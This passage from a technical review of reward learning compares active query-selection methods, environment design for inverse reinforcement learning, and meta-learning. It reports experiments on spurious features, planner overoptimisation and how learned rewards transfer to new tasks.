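| Full IMPEC | 2 |
| Without deduced comparisons | 3 |
| Without active selection | 4 |
| Without ranking (information gain alone) | 6 |
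| Random queries | 6 |

Ranking seems to have mattered at least as much as selection, but these counts are too close to tell their effects apart. Even the difference between 2 and 6 is not statistically significant (p = 0.082).

More data eventually helped here, unlike in Reacher and itch scratching. With 900 random comparisons, some runs still failed, but with 1,500 the results were about as stable as IMPEC's. Chen and colleagues describe this as ten times the data, but they count only the 150 random pairs that IMPEC started with. IMPEC used another 150 comparisons while sorting, so 1,500 is about five times its total.

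### Later evidence

Later studies have found similar failures in other tasks. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained rewards for a simulated robot that had to pick up the larger of two cubes. In training, the larger cube was always red and the smaller one blue. The standard reward model correctly predicted 98% of held-out answers, but only 54% after the researchers swapped the colours. When the model learned from camera images, its accuracy fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

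No choice of questions from that collection could have separated size from colour. Methods that did not use reasons effectively barely improved, even with ten times as many comparisons. A reason can supply information that a choice between two options leaves out. Hwang and colleagues attached a simulated reason to each answer, such as "the cube is larger", and trained the reward so that this reason alone accounted for the choice. They also trained it on a second task in which the larger cube was blue. Accuracy with swapped colours rose to 82%, compared with 60% for training on both tasks without reasons. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the answers still gave 78%.

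Selection can help when the false features are known in advance. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, add ties to the training data, which are pairs that are equally good but differ in a false feature. They choose the ties with the largest reward gaps under the current model, because those are where it relies most on the false feature. In one test, a language model recommended hotels, and details such as the building's age were correlated with quality in training but had the opposite correlation in the test. The model picked the better hotel 92.1% of the time with 500 chosen ties, compared with 74.6% with 500 random ones. The program made the ties by changing features that the researchers knew were irrelevant, so the method does not discover false features or reduce the number of human answers needed.

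People's answers can lead to the same failure. In *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026), a simulated robot had to open a drawer. One of the researchers compared 300 pairs of clips without being told which was better, and a reward trained on these answers predicted held-out answers with 97% accuracy. The robot's planner started from a policy that copied earlier behaviour and opened the drawer in all ten runs. At each step, the planner generated 256 variations on the policy's plan and favoured those the reward scored highest. When it favoured them strongly, the drawer stayed shut in all 20 runs.

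The problem came from 55 pairs in which the researcher could not tell the two options apart. When Bakshi and Bose used the true reward to order all 300 pairs, the drawer opened in six of ten runs, and leaving out 55 random pairs gave the same result. When they left out the 55 difficult pairs instead, the drawer never opened. This weakens the case for easy questions, because the planner needed the order of some pairs that people find hard to judge.

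Unlike the 50-round experiment, this study found a clear benefit from asking about the robot's own behaviour. With 500 simulated answers about stored clips, the robot opened the drawer in 11 of 20 runs under strong optimisation. When half of the answers were about the planner's trajectories instead, it succeeded in eight of ten, and the average true return rose from 504 to 834. Optimisation can also help, as in a window-opening task where it improved the true return at every number of answers tested.

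Held-out accuracy did not predict which rewards would fail. The reward trained on 500 stored comparisons of the drawer task had 88% accuracy, but its scores for the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns. *CriticHack* (2026) reports a similar gap for rewards based on camera images. A robot's success rate can rise during training while it handles the wrong object more often, because that mistake looks like progress. The paper recommends checking how a reward scores the policy's own failures before optimising it.

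Bakshi and Bose used this kind of check to set how strongly the planner optimised the reward. They ranked 100 pairs of the planner's proposals by true return and measured the reward's accuracy on them. The drawer then opened in every run. For the reward trained on human answers, the check turned optimisation off entirely. On a real robot, a person would have to judge the 100 pairs. When the person who had trained the reward judged them, the drawer opened in only five runs out of ten, partly because that person called about 70% of the pairs ties, and the remaining, easier pairs made the reward look more accurate than it was.

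## Choosing questions when the new task is known

Bakshi and Bose tested a reward on the planner's own proposals, which are the choices the robot would face. A program can also choose its questions based on those choices, if its designers know enough about the new task. For example, they might have a simulator of the new robot or a sample of the texts that the reward will have to score.

Information gain makes no use of such knowledge, because it values all information about the weights equally.

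### Certainty that changes no decision

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot that collects food for someone whose tastes it does not know. A cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn lie on a small grid, and the robot can make only four moves. Only two routes could be best. Both collect the cherry and neither collects the pear, so the choice between them depends only on the person's taste for the apple and the corn, and two questions are enough. A program that tries to learn every taste equally well asks about all four foods.

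Continuous problems can have the same structure. In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) drew 3,000 random sets of weights for a simulated car and compared them with the weights of a simulated user. The errors in the weights varied smoothly, but the errors in the resulting paths fell into a few narrow groups, because many different weights produce nearly the same path.

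With flexible models, a program can even gain a lot of information that is useless for the new task. In *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*, Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) prove that a program fitting a Gaussian process can gain unlimited information about a function while learning almost nothing about the interval where it has to make predictions, by taking measurements further and further away from that interval. They also simulated a task with two categories and a pool of 100,000 examples. Choosing examples by information gain led to extreme ones being picked, and did far worse than random selection. The questions asked for labels, not preferences, but the acquisition function was the same.

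### Maximum regret

Wilde and colleagues choose questions by regret, which is the cost of the robot's path divided by the cost of the best path, both calculated with the person's own weights. If the robot's path has a cost of 30 and the best path has a cost of 10, the regret is 3.

Their program samples many sets of weights and finds the best path for each. It then scores pairs of paths, where A is the best path for weights w₁ and B is the best path for weights w₂:

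score = P(w₁) × P(w₂) × [cost of A under w₂ / cost of B under w₂ + cost of B under w₁ / cost of A under w₁]

The probabilities come from the posterior, so a pair scores highly only if both sets of weights are still plausible. The bracket is large when each path would be a bad choice for someone who wanted the other. The program asks about the pair with the highest score, and the answer makes one of these two bad choices less likely. Such questions also tend to be easy to answer. In the driving task, simulated users picked the better path 94% of the time on average, compared with 84% when questions were chosen by information gain.

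The researchers compared information gain and maximum regret over ten queries in three simulated tasks. With four driving features, both methods led to equally good paths, although information gain estimated the weights better. With extra features, information gain made little progress after the sixth query, while maximum regret reduced the average path error almost to zero by the eighth.

In the third task, a mobile robot crossed a building with 18 areas that its user wanted it to use or avoid. Both methods estimated the weights poorly, but maximum regret found the best path in nearly every run after five queries. With information gain, the robot's path was still about 15% worse than the best one after eight queries. The program chose from at most 32 paths for each start and goal, and five perfectly informative answers are enough to identify one of them.

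All of these results were measured on the same task the questions were about. To study transfer, Wilde and colleagues moved the other car to five new starting positions and tested 200 estimates for each of 40 simulated users. Path error in the original situation predicted path error in the new ones well, with a correlation of 0.92, compared with 0.28 for weight error. With the extra driving features, the correlations were 0.80 and 0.27. In the building, neither error predicted how well the robot would do between a new start and goal. Each weight there applies to one area, so finding a good route between two points teaches the robot little about areas on other routes.

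Maximum regret therefore suits someone who needs one good trajectory better than someone who needs a reward to reuse. *APReL* (Bıyık, Talati and Sadigh), a software library for learning rewards from comparisons, includes maximum regret only as an extra benchmark because the method searches for the best trajectory rather than the reward function.

### Information about which policy is best

Maximum regret can ask only about paths that are optimal for some set of weights. Information-directed reward learning, the method of Lindner and colleagues, allows any question that helps to choose between plausible policies:

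1. Draw several reward functions from the posterior and find a good policy for each.
2. Pick the two policies whose difference in expected total reward is most uncertain.
3. Ask the question with the highest information gain about that difference.

In the food example, the cherry adds the same amount to both routes and cancels out of the difference, so the program does not ask about it. The program also does little to distinguish policies already known to be almost equally good.

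The method worked best in a simulated corridor, where a swimming robot had to move forward and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated clips instead of comparing them. After 20 ratings, the robot's policy fell short of the best policy by 2.4 points, compared with 11.8 when questions were chosen at random and 13.3 when they were chosen for information gain about the reward. The learned reward was not necessarily more accurate overall. The method first selected clips near the start, then clips further along as the robot learned to move, while the other methods spread their questions over the whole corridor.

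With comparisons, the advantage was less consistent. It was small in the driving task. Across eight standard robot simulations with 1,400 comparisons each, the method learned faster on average but did worse than random selection in a few, including HalfCheetah. It also took about 80 hours of computing instead of 20, because it had to keep training the candidate policies.

Other researchers also distinguish learning a reward from learning to act. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use a separate acquisition function for each goal when learning from demonstrations. Identifying the better of two actions may be enough for a program to act well, even if their exact rewards remain uncertain. *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that the queries that most improve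 a reward model overall may do little to improve the policy, and that choosing queries to match the current policy made better use of human feedback.

A program that learns only enough to act well in one place may be unprepared for another. After its two questions, the food robot would know nothing about pears, which would matter if the next grid had one within reach. Lindner and colleagues acknowledge that their method "might not be best for learning a reward model that generalizes well", and suggest looking for rewards that lead to good policies across many environments.

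### Agreement on target behaviour

Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues, in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, make the target part of the formula. The designer supplies a function f that scores how well two rewards agree on target behaviour. Ideally, the program would choose questions that bring the learned reward into agreement with the person's true one. It does not know the true reward, so it uses a substitute:

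1. Draw two sets of weights, w and w′, from the posterior. Treat w as the learned reward and w′ as the truth, and calculate f(w, w′).
2. Repeat for many pairs. The average is the agreement the program expects if it stops asking now.
3. For each candidate query, work out what that average would become after each possible answer, and weight the results by how likely the answers are.
4. Ask the query with the highest expected agreement.

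The third step would be slow if the program had to draw new samples for every possible answer. Bayes' rule lets it reweight the current samples instead. Each of the two draws brings in a division by the overall probability of the answer, and weighting by that probability cancels one of the divisions:

score(query) = sum over answers of E[P(answer | w) × P(answer | w′) × f(w, w′)] / E[P(answer | w)]

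E is again the posterior average. After an answer, pairs of rewards count most when both predicted that answer. Since f does not depend on the query, the program can calculate it once per pair and use it to score every candidate query.

Ellis and colleagues tried three versions of f. The first measures how confidently each reward predicts the choices that a person with the other reward would make between target trajectories. The second is the EPIC distance with its sign reversed. The third compares how likely people with each reward are to choose each trajectory from a target set. The first and third need examples of target behaviour but no answers about them, which helps when the target is hard for people to judge, as with long or technical texts.

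Suppose a robot carries a mug across a desk with a laptop on it, and will later work at a dining table with no laptop. It doesn't know whether the person prefers a detour around the laptop or a short path past it, or whether they want the mug kept at a distance or brought within reach. The four combinations of these preferences are equally likely. The robot can ask about either preference, but the laptop question is easier to answer, so the person's answer matches their preference 95% of the time, compared with 80% for the question about the mug's distance.

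Let f be 1 if two rewards choose the same path at the dining table and 0 if they don't. Only the preference about distance from the person affects that choice, so two randomly drawn rewards agree half the time at first. An answer about that preference makes one side of it 80% likely, which raises the chance of agreement to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

| | Before asking | Laptop question | Person question |
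|---|---|---|---|
| Information gain, in bits | | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| Expected agreement at the dining table | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Chance that two draws are the same candidate | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.34 |

Information gain selects the question about the laptop, while agreement at the dining table selects the one about the person. Information gain wastes only one question here. After one answer about the laptop, a second would yield just 0.17 bits, so the program would ask about the person next. If there were ten irrelevant preferences, each with an equally easy question, it would ask all ten questions before the one about the person.

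The last row of the table uses a different f, which is 1 only if the two draws are identical. This f rewards certainty about all the weights, and it selects the laptop question, as information gain does. To obtain information gain exactly, Ellis and colleagues replace f with the logarithm of the probability of w after the answer. The average over w′ then cancels the denominator, and the score becomes the negative expected entropy of the posterior, so the query expected to leave the least uncertainty about the weights scores highest. Information gain is a special case of the formula only in a loose sense, because the substituted f does not depend on w′ and changes with every answer.

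The draws will also agree perfectly if every plausible reward contains the same false rule, as may have happened in the grid worlds with rippling water, so agreement does not show that they are accurate. This method cannot learn the weight of a feature that never varies in the source.

### Three changes of setting

Ellis and colleagues tested their method in three settings with simulated answers, about 95% of which favoured the option with the higher true reward.

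In the first test, each trajectory was a list of 15 numbers, one per feature, drawn from a standard bell curve. In the target task, ten of the features took values very close to either −1 or +1, while the other five kept their old distribution. The weights stayed the same. Over 50 runs, the rewards learned with the first and third versions of f agreed with the true reward better than those learned with information gain, and each version did best on its own measure of agreement. This change of task was much milder than removing the laptop, because the ten altered features kept the same average and almost exactly the same variance, so no weight became irrelevant.

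The second test used a simulated robot that feeds a patient. The program asked questions about a Sawyer arm, which the researchers had, and they scored the learned reward on a Jaco arm, a different model. The true reward was minus the distance between the end of the arm and a goal position, so the program had to learn only where the goal was. All three versions of f beat information gain on all three measures, averaged over 100 runs.

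The third test moved from a forum for veterinary questions to one for philosophy, both on Reddit. The program compared comments on the same post, using 11 features such as sentiment, reading difficulty and relevance to the post. Both versions of f again did better than information gain. The comments were real, but the preferences came from 50 random sets of weights that applied to both forums, so the test could not show whether people value the same things in a veterinary answer and a philosophical one.

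Ellis and colleagues write in their introduction that they improved on the previous best method "by up to 85%" in learning rewards that transfer. They do not say which experiment or measure produced this figure, but it is presumably the largest gain on one of their measures of agreement, since those are the results they report. It does not mean 85% fewer questions, and it does not describe how well a robot behaved, because they did not train policies on the learned rewards. They compared their method only with information gain, so the experiments don't show how many answers it saves over random queries.

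The method chooses one question at a time, without planning later ones. Ellis and colleagues prove that this achieves at least 63% of the best possible expected improvement if answers never reduce expected agreement and each question becomes less valuable as others are answered. They do not show that any of their three measures meets those conditions. In the forum test, the first version of f beat the third on the third's own measure, which they suggest may be because the method chooses questions one at a time.

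Their experiments involved few parameters, and they left large neural networks to future work. Zhou and Biyik note that any acquisition function calculated from samples would work with the neural networks their method samples, but they did not test one based on agreement in a target. Merker and colleagues aim their "targeted" questions at neglected features, not at the decisions in a new task.

### Choosing a treatment

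In *Targeted Active Learning for Preference-Based Treatment Effects on Multivariate Outcomes*, Giordani, Even and colleagues (2026) compare several goals for choosing questions while keeping everything else the same. They consider two drug treatments for Parkinson's disease, levodopa and dopamine agonists. Each affects 13 outcomes, including tremor, sleep and hallucinations. To choose between the drugs, a program has to learn how clinicians weigh these outcomes. The program shows a clinician two outcome profiles for the same kind of patient, and the clinician picks the better one.

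The target is a known group of patients, with estimates of what each of two drugs would do for them. For each patient, the program calculates the probability that a clinician would prefer an outcome under one drug to an outcome under the other. It then chooses the question with the highest information gain about that probability, averaged over the group.

The researchers simulated 2,000 patients based on real patients' records, and also simulated the clinician's answers. In one scenario, the agonist reduced tremor but worsened cognition, so the better drug depended on the patient and on the clinician's priorities. The table shows the average squared error in the estimated probabilities, multiplied by 1,000. All the methods started with the same 20 random comparisons.

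| What the questions target | 40 comparisons | 80 | 120 | 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (random) | 12.4 | 10.6 | 6.0 | 4.7 |
| The whole preference function | 13.2 | 8.7 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Each comparison between the drugs' outcomes | 11.7 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| The overall choice between the drugs | 6.3 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 0.3 |

Choosing questions for information gain about the whole preference function was no better than choosing them at random at 40 comparisons, but clearly better by 150. The third row uses a method from Bickford Smith and colleagues that chooses questions for information gain about the answers to individual target questions. By 150 comparisons, it did almost as well as the method that targets the overall choice, so targeting that choice directly helped most when there were few answers.

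The targeted method also led to better prescriptions. After 80 comparisons, its expected loss from choosing the wrong drug was about a third of the loss with the method in the third row and a quarter of the loss with ordinary information gain. This advantage grew when the drugs' effects were twice as large. When the drugs had almost the same effects, all three active methods performed about equally well and beat random selection.

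Giordani and colleagues treated the estimated effects of the drugs as certain and assumed a single, average clinician. They have not yet tested the method on real clinicians, who may disagree with one another or give inconsistent answers.

### If the target is wrong

Suppose the mug robot goes to another desk with a laptop after all. A program that chose its questions for the dining table would have learned nothing about the laptop, however many answers it had collected, because another question about the person always raises the expected agreement at the table a little, while a question about the laptop never does. A program using information gain would have asked about the laptop too early for the dining table task, but a program with the wrong target might never ask about it.

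Guessing too broadly seems to do less harm. Bickford Smith and colleagues trained a network to tell handwritten 1s from 7s, using a pool that contained all ten digits. Their method selected useful images when given examples of the target, and did about as well when given random images from the pool instead. But the pool included plenty of 1s and 7s, so the random images were a vague description of the target rather than a false one. The task was also image recognition, not preference learning.

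Giordani and colleagues warn that, even with a correct target, their method may learn less accurate preferences for groups that are rare among the target patients, because those groups have little influence on the average it tries to improve. Neither they nor Ellis and colleagues deliberately gave a program the wrong target to measure how much worse it performed.

A designer who is unsure of the target can average f over several possibilities. Suppose there is a 90% chance that the mug robot will work at the dining table and a 10% chance that it will work somewhere where only the laptop matters. The program would still begin with the person question and repeat it once. If the two answers agreed, asking a third time would add little, so the program would ask about the laptop next.

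## Choosing situations when the new task is not known

Even if designers cannot list the likely targets and average over them, a program can still choose to consult the person in situations where different parts of the reward affect what the person does or prefers. For example, an adjustable gripper would have let the dish robot learn about gentleness.

Most of the theory behind this idea comes from inverse reinforcement learning, in which an expert performs a task and a program works out which reward would explain the behaviour.

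### Finding a reward by binary search

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) studies a program that acts for the same person in one task after another. The reward in each task is the sum of a task reward, which the program knows, and the person's general preferences, which it doesn't. In parallel parking, for example, the task reward is for getting into the space, and the general preferences include not boxing in the neighbouring cars.

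A program that can set the tasks can find the unknown part of a person's reward by binary search. Suppose the reward for being in some state is between −1 and 1, and the person can either stay there or move to a state worth 0. If they stay, the reward is at least 0, so the next task subtracts 0.5 from the reward for staying. If they then leave, the original reward is between 0 and 0.5. Each demonstration halves the range, which is about 0.002 wide after ten.

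A complete demonstration shows what the person would do from every starting state, so the program can run all these searches at once, and the number of demonstrations does not depend on the number of states. Finding the rewards of 50 states this precisely takes 500 bits, so a program that used comparisons would need at least 500 two-option questions instead of ten demonstrations.

Amin and colleagues also consider tasks that the program cannot choose. The program proposes a behaviour for each task, and the person demonstrates a better one only if the proposal falls short by more than ε. With d unknown weights, their algorithm makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, even if an adversary picks the tasks. No algorithm can guarantee fewer than about d log(1/ε). However, a program can make few mistakes without learning the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy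 the first demonstration forever and learn nothing about preferences that matter in other tasks.

### Mazes that expose a wrong estimate

In practice, it is often easier to move obstacles than to change what a task pays. Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2022), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the program choose among environments that share one unknown reward but have different dynamics. It picks the environment with the highest score:

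score(environment) = min over policies of the average over plausible rewards of (best possible return − policy's return)

A high score means that the plausible rewards favour incompatible behaviour, so no single policy does well under all of them. A demonstration in a high-scoring environment should help to tell these rewards apart. If every environment scores zero, the average of the plausible rewards already leads to the best behaviour in every environment.

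The test used a maze with three goals and several strips of lava. In a fixed maze, the expert always walks to the nearest goal, so more demonstrations would never reveal the other two. When the program could move the walls, it found all three goals and most of the lava after three mazes, with two demonstrations in each. Three mazes with randomly placed walls did not reveal all the goals.

They also tested four tasks with continuous movement, using 50 demonstrations per method. The table shows how well new policies, trained on the learned rewards, performed in ten environments where the expert had given no demonstrations. A score of 100 matches the expert, and 0 matches random actions.

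| Task | One environment | Several, chosen at random | Several, chosen by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 52 | 53 | 71 |
| Hopping robot | 34 | 56 | 52 |
| Running robot | 16 | 40 | 35 |
| Swimming robot | 44 | 53 | 69 |

Using several environments helped the three robots, even when the environments were chosen at random. Choosing them deliberately instead raised the average in two tasks and lowered it in the other two, and none of these differences was large compared with the variation between runs. So these tests are stronger evidence for using several environments than for any particular way of choosing them.

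### What an environment can reveal

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues proved how many demonstrations their method needs, which Kleine Buening and colleagues did not do for theirs. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with the same weights in every environment. They also assume that the expert usually picks better actions but sometimes makes mistakes, at a rate the program knows.

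The method measures how much the expert's behaviour in an environment would change if the weights changed slightly in some direction. A direction is any combination of changes to the weights, such as raising the weight on gentleness alone. If a small change would alter the behaviour a lot, a few demonstrations are enough to estimate the weights in that direction. When the change has no effect on behaviour, as with potential shaping or changes to rewards in unreachable states, no number of demonstrations in that environment will help estimate the weights in that direction.

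For environment P, a matrix M_P holds this information for all directions. It is the second derivative, with respect to the weights, of the best value the expert can achieve. (That value includes a bonus for varied actions, which is how the model represents the expert's randomness.) Information from separate rounds adds up, so the program can score each environment by comparing what it would add with the total so far:

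score(P) = max over directions v of (vᵀ M_P v) / (vᵀ M_total v)

Suppose there are ten kitchens. In nine, the gripper force is fixed, and a demonstration gives one unit of information about speed and none about gentleness. In the tenth, a demonstration gives one unit about gentleness and none about speed. After one demonstration in each kitchen, the program has nine units about speed and one about gentleness. An ordinary kitchen now scores 1/9 and the tenth scores 1, so the program returns to the tenth until the totals are equal, then splits its visits evenly between the tenth and the other nine as a group. After 100 demonstrations, it has 50 units about each feature. Visiting the kitchens in turn would give 90 units about speed and 10 about gentleness, and would take 500 demonstrations to reach 50 about gentleness.

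In this example, the units are the same whatever the owner wants. In general, M_P depends on the true weights, which the program has yet to learn, and a poor early estimate could make an uninformative environment look useful. The method therefore has two phases:

1. In the warm-up, the program visits the environments in turn, a schedule known as round-robin, and then estimates the weights.
2. In the active phase, it calculates the scores from the current estimate, requests demonstrations in the highest-scoring environment, updates the estimate and repeats.

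The theory requires the warm-up to continue until the program has enough information in every direction that any available environment can reveal. The number of environments affects how long the warm-up lasts, but not how fast the error falls afterwards.

### Estimation error and transfer bias

Villin and colleagues prove a bound on how much the learned reward can lose in any new environment, including one that was never available for demonstrations. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it is:

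loss ≤ (d* × d_U) / N + g × B²

The first part, (d* × d_U) / N, is estimation error. N is the total number of demonstrations, and d_U is the number of independent directions that the available environments together reveal. The factor d* is at least proportional to d_U and grows if chance events make the demonstrations noisier. Reducing estimation error tenfold takes about ten times as many demonstrations, because the loss depends on the square of the errors in the weights, and those errors shrink with the square root of N, as they do for comparisons.

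The second part, g × B², is transfer bias. g measures how strongly the best behaviour in the new environment depends on directions that no available environment reveals, and B is the maximum length of the weight vector. The demonstrations give no information about the weights in those directions, so the estimate could be wrong by as much as 2B. The bias does not depend on N. If estimation error were 0.4 after 100 demonstrations and the bias were 0.1, the bound would be 0.5. After 1,000 demonstrations it would fall to 0.14, but it could never fall below 0.1.

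For a dish robot that has seen only fixed grippers, g is zero in another kitchen with a fixed gripper and positive in one with an adjustable gripper. Choosing well among the old kitchens reduces only the estimation error. Reducing the bias requires adding a different kind of kitchen.

The bound applies if the warm-up takes up at most half the rounds and each round has a limited number of demonstrations. The constants it leaves out also depend on the new environment. An expert who is slightly mistaken about the goal adds another error that more demonstrations cannot remove.

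### Random problems and a hundred mazes

The first test of the method used random decision problems with 20 states and five actions. Each set contained ten environments, and the program could request 100 demonstrations. When all ten environments gave the same information, choosing among them had no advantage, and even copying the expert's actions without learning a reward worked about as well.

The advantage was clearest when some environments were nearly interchangeable and others were unlike the rest. In those cases, the program concentrated on environments that transferred well to many others and on the most isolated one. When the environments differed more evenly, its choices closely matched round-robin.

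After the 100 demonstrations, the researchers tested each learned reward in 1,000 unseen environments. Actions had random outcomes in these environments but fixed outcomes in the ones used for learning. The table gives the worst loss across the unseen environments, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs.

| How the program chose environments | Evenly diverse set | Unevenly diverse set |
|---|---|---|
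| Active from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Warm-up, then active | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Method of Kleine Buening and colleagues | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| One fixed environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active selection without a warm-up reduced the worst loss by 36% compared with round-robin in the uneven sets, but by only 9% in the even ones. The available environments mattered more than the method of choosing among them, since round-robin on an even set did far better than active selection on an uneven one.

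The second test used sets of 100 mazes, each with 49 squares and three goals of different value. Active selection without a warm-up needed 20 demonstrations to reach the worst-case loss that round-robin reached with 100. The loss was measured on the same 100 mazes available for demonstrations, so this test, unlike the previous one, does not cover unseen environments. The two-phase version caught up with active selection after about 60 demonstrations.

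The theory requires a warm-up, but in the uneven random problems, spending a third of the demonstrations on it increased the final loss by about 15%. Planning every visit before seeing any demonstrations worked fairly well on the random problems but did worse than round-robin in the mazes.

About a third of the mazes were unsolvable because walls cut off every goal, and the program often chose them. If the rest of such a maze is open, the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that none of the squares it can reach is worth more than the others. In a solvable maze, the expert heads for a goal and leaves many of those squares unvisited. Unsolvable mazes can therefore be informative, although Kleine Buening and colleagues had written that they "yield no information at all". The inference from wandering relies on the model of the expert, because a real person in an impossible maze might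 simply stop.

With the same number of demonstrations, choosing the environments produced a reward that worked better in 1,000 environments that the program had no information about. This is evidence that targeted questions need not narrow the estimate. The selection rule targeted whatever was most uncertain across a varied set of environments, whereas methods for a known task are designed to ignore anything that task does not need.

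The evidence is still limited. All the demonstrations came from simulated experts in small problems, where a program can list every state and calculate the best policy exactly. The reward had the form the method assumed, and the experts made mistakes at exactly the rate it assumed.

### From demonstrations to comparisons

The figure of 20 demonstrations does not carry over to comparisons, because 20 demonstrations of 100 steps each contained 2,000 choices among five actions, while 20 comparisons provide at most 20 bits. An unsolvable maze would also be less useful with comparisons. A hundred random steps are good evidence of indifference, but a single answer looks the same whether the person was indifferent or had a preference.

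In another respect, comparisons need less variety in the environment than demonstrations do. An expert in the three-goal maze never walks to a distant goal while a nearer one is open, but a program can show someone a path to each and ask which is better. The program has to change the environment only to learn about features that are the same for every path in the current one.

Much of the method should carry over. With a linear reward and Bradley-Terry answers, one comparison gives this much information about a direction v:

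information = p(1 − p) × [v · (features of A − features of B)]²

Here p is the probability that the person picks A. Information from separate answers adds up, so a program can score each environment by the most informative pair it allows. Since p depends on the unknown weights, a poor early estimate of them could make the scores inaccurate here too, which is the reason for a warm-up. The transfer bias would also remain, because the information is zero along any direction where the two options never differ.

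Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, present a program that asks a person to compare two responses to a prompt. From a fixed set of prompts, it chooses the prompt and pair of responses whose reward gap is most uncertain. Das and colleagues prove that the loss on the worst prompt in the set falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of answers.

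They also construct a problem in which choosing prompts at random fails. Of 1,000 prompts, 999 test the same direction. The remaining prompt tests another direction, and a program that has learned only from the others would pick the worse response to it. With 50 random questions, there is at least a 90% chance that the program never asks about the odd prompt, gets consistent answers to its questions and chooses wrongly on the odd one, with a loss of 6.9. A program that asks about the prompt where it is most uncertain reaches the odd one by its second question.

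In this case, random questions give the narrower estimate. However, the example depends on judging a reward by its worst prompt. The average loss over all 1,000 prompts is only about 0.007. The guarantee also covers only the prompts in the set, and each prompt involves a single choice, so there are no dynamics that could change.

None of these papers proves a bound on the loss under new dynamics for a reward learned from comparisons. In the proof for demonstrations, the same kind of matrix measures both how much information the expert's behaviour gives about the reward and how much loss an error in the reward would cause. With comparisons, the information depends on the pairs shown, but the loss still depends on what the robot can do under the new dynamics. A proof would have to show that the available pairs give information about every direction in which an error in the reward would cause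 loss under those dynamics.

The closest practical test is by Tung, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *CRED*. Their program designs an environment for each comparison:

1. It draws many sets of weights from the posterior and keeps a diverse selection.
2. For a proposed environment, it finds the best trajectory for each of these sets of weights.
3. It scores every pair of trajectories by information gain and keeps the best pair.
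4. It proposes further environments, using the earlier scores to guess which will do well, and finally asks about the best pair it has found.

The researchers varied the wind in a lunar lander simulation, the positions of objects on a table and the surfaces of streets on a delivery route. Without environment design, the program learned more slowly or ended with a less accurate reward in all three tasks. Designed environments also beat random ones in all but one comparison. The exception was a method that showed random routes through random street surfaces.

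Twenty-five people then answered six queries per method in each of two tasks. Their instructions were to keep a robot's path away from electronics on a table and to keep a delivery robot off asphalt, so the estimates could be compared with a known reward. In the table task, the median correlation with that reward was 0.97 for designed environments and 0.75 for random paths in random environments, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the delivery task, the medians were 0.78 and 0.57, a significant difference. Participants also found the designed queries easier to answer. Both methods picked pairs of trajectories by information gain but generated the trajectories differently, so the human study does not isolate the effect of designing the environment.

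Tung and colleagues measured accuracy over a grid of feature values, not by the robot's behaviour in new places. An earlier version of the work, *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (2025), tested learned rewards in new environments, including a navigation task based on street maps, and reports that they generalised better than rewards learned by previous methods.

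All of these methods assume that the same weights apply in every situation. If the weights differ between situations, as with the mug and the knife, answers from one situation would raise the estimate of a weight and answers from another would lower it. Varying the situation would then reveal a problem with the model, but collecting more answers would not fix it.

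## Borrowing from earlier tasks and other people

A program learns more from each answer when the questions are good and the situations varied. It can also manage with few answers if it has already learned most of the reward from earlier tasks or other people. Merker and colleagues did something similar within a single task by using an informed prior. With a large collection of old comparisons, the program needs new answers only to learn how this task or person differs from the ones it knows.

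### A head start from earlier tasks

A robot that can judge attempts to open windows and drawers already has much of what it needs to judge attempts to open a door. Hejna and Sadigh (2022) relied on this overlap in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*. They didn't try to choose better questions because they thought that, in practice, this saved few questions compared with choosing at random.

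Their method uses meta-learning, which means training on many tasks in a way that makes the next one quick to learn. Training one reward model on all the earlier tasks at once would not achieve this. If half of them reward an open drawer and half a closed one, the average reward is indifferent to the drawer. Meta-learning looks instead for starting weights that become good after a small adjustment:

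minimise over starting weights: sum over earlier tasks i of lossᵢ(start − α × gradient of lossᵢ)

Here lossᵢ measures how badly the reward model predicts the answers for task i. Subtracting the gradient, multiplied by a step size α, moves the weights in the direction that reduces this loss fastest. The starting weights may not predict any task well by themselves. For the drawer, they might already track how far it is open, so a few answers are enough to show whether it should be open.

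Hejna and Sadigh tested the method on Meta-World, a set of simulated jobs for a robot arm. They trained the starting weights on ten jobs and then taught the robot six others. They mainly compared the method with PEBBLE, which learns each job from scratch and had needed up to 50,000 artificial answers on some of them. With a twentieth as many answers, PEBBLE learned nothing useful, but the pretrained reward led to behaviour as good as training on the true reward in every job except pressing a button.

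Cutting 50,000 questions by a factor of 20 still leaves 2,500, far more than anyone would want to answer. The pretraining also used 1.5 million artificial comparisons, 6,000 for each of 25 variations of each of the ten jobs. The 20-fold cut therefore applies only to answers about the new job, and it depends on already having rewards for the old ones. The choice of questions made less difference than the starting weights. Choosing questions on which several copies of the reward model disagreed helped with some jobs, especially opening a drawer, but did no better than random selection on others.

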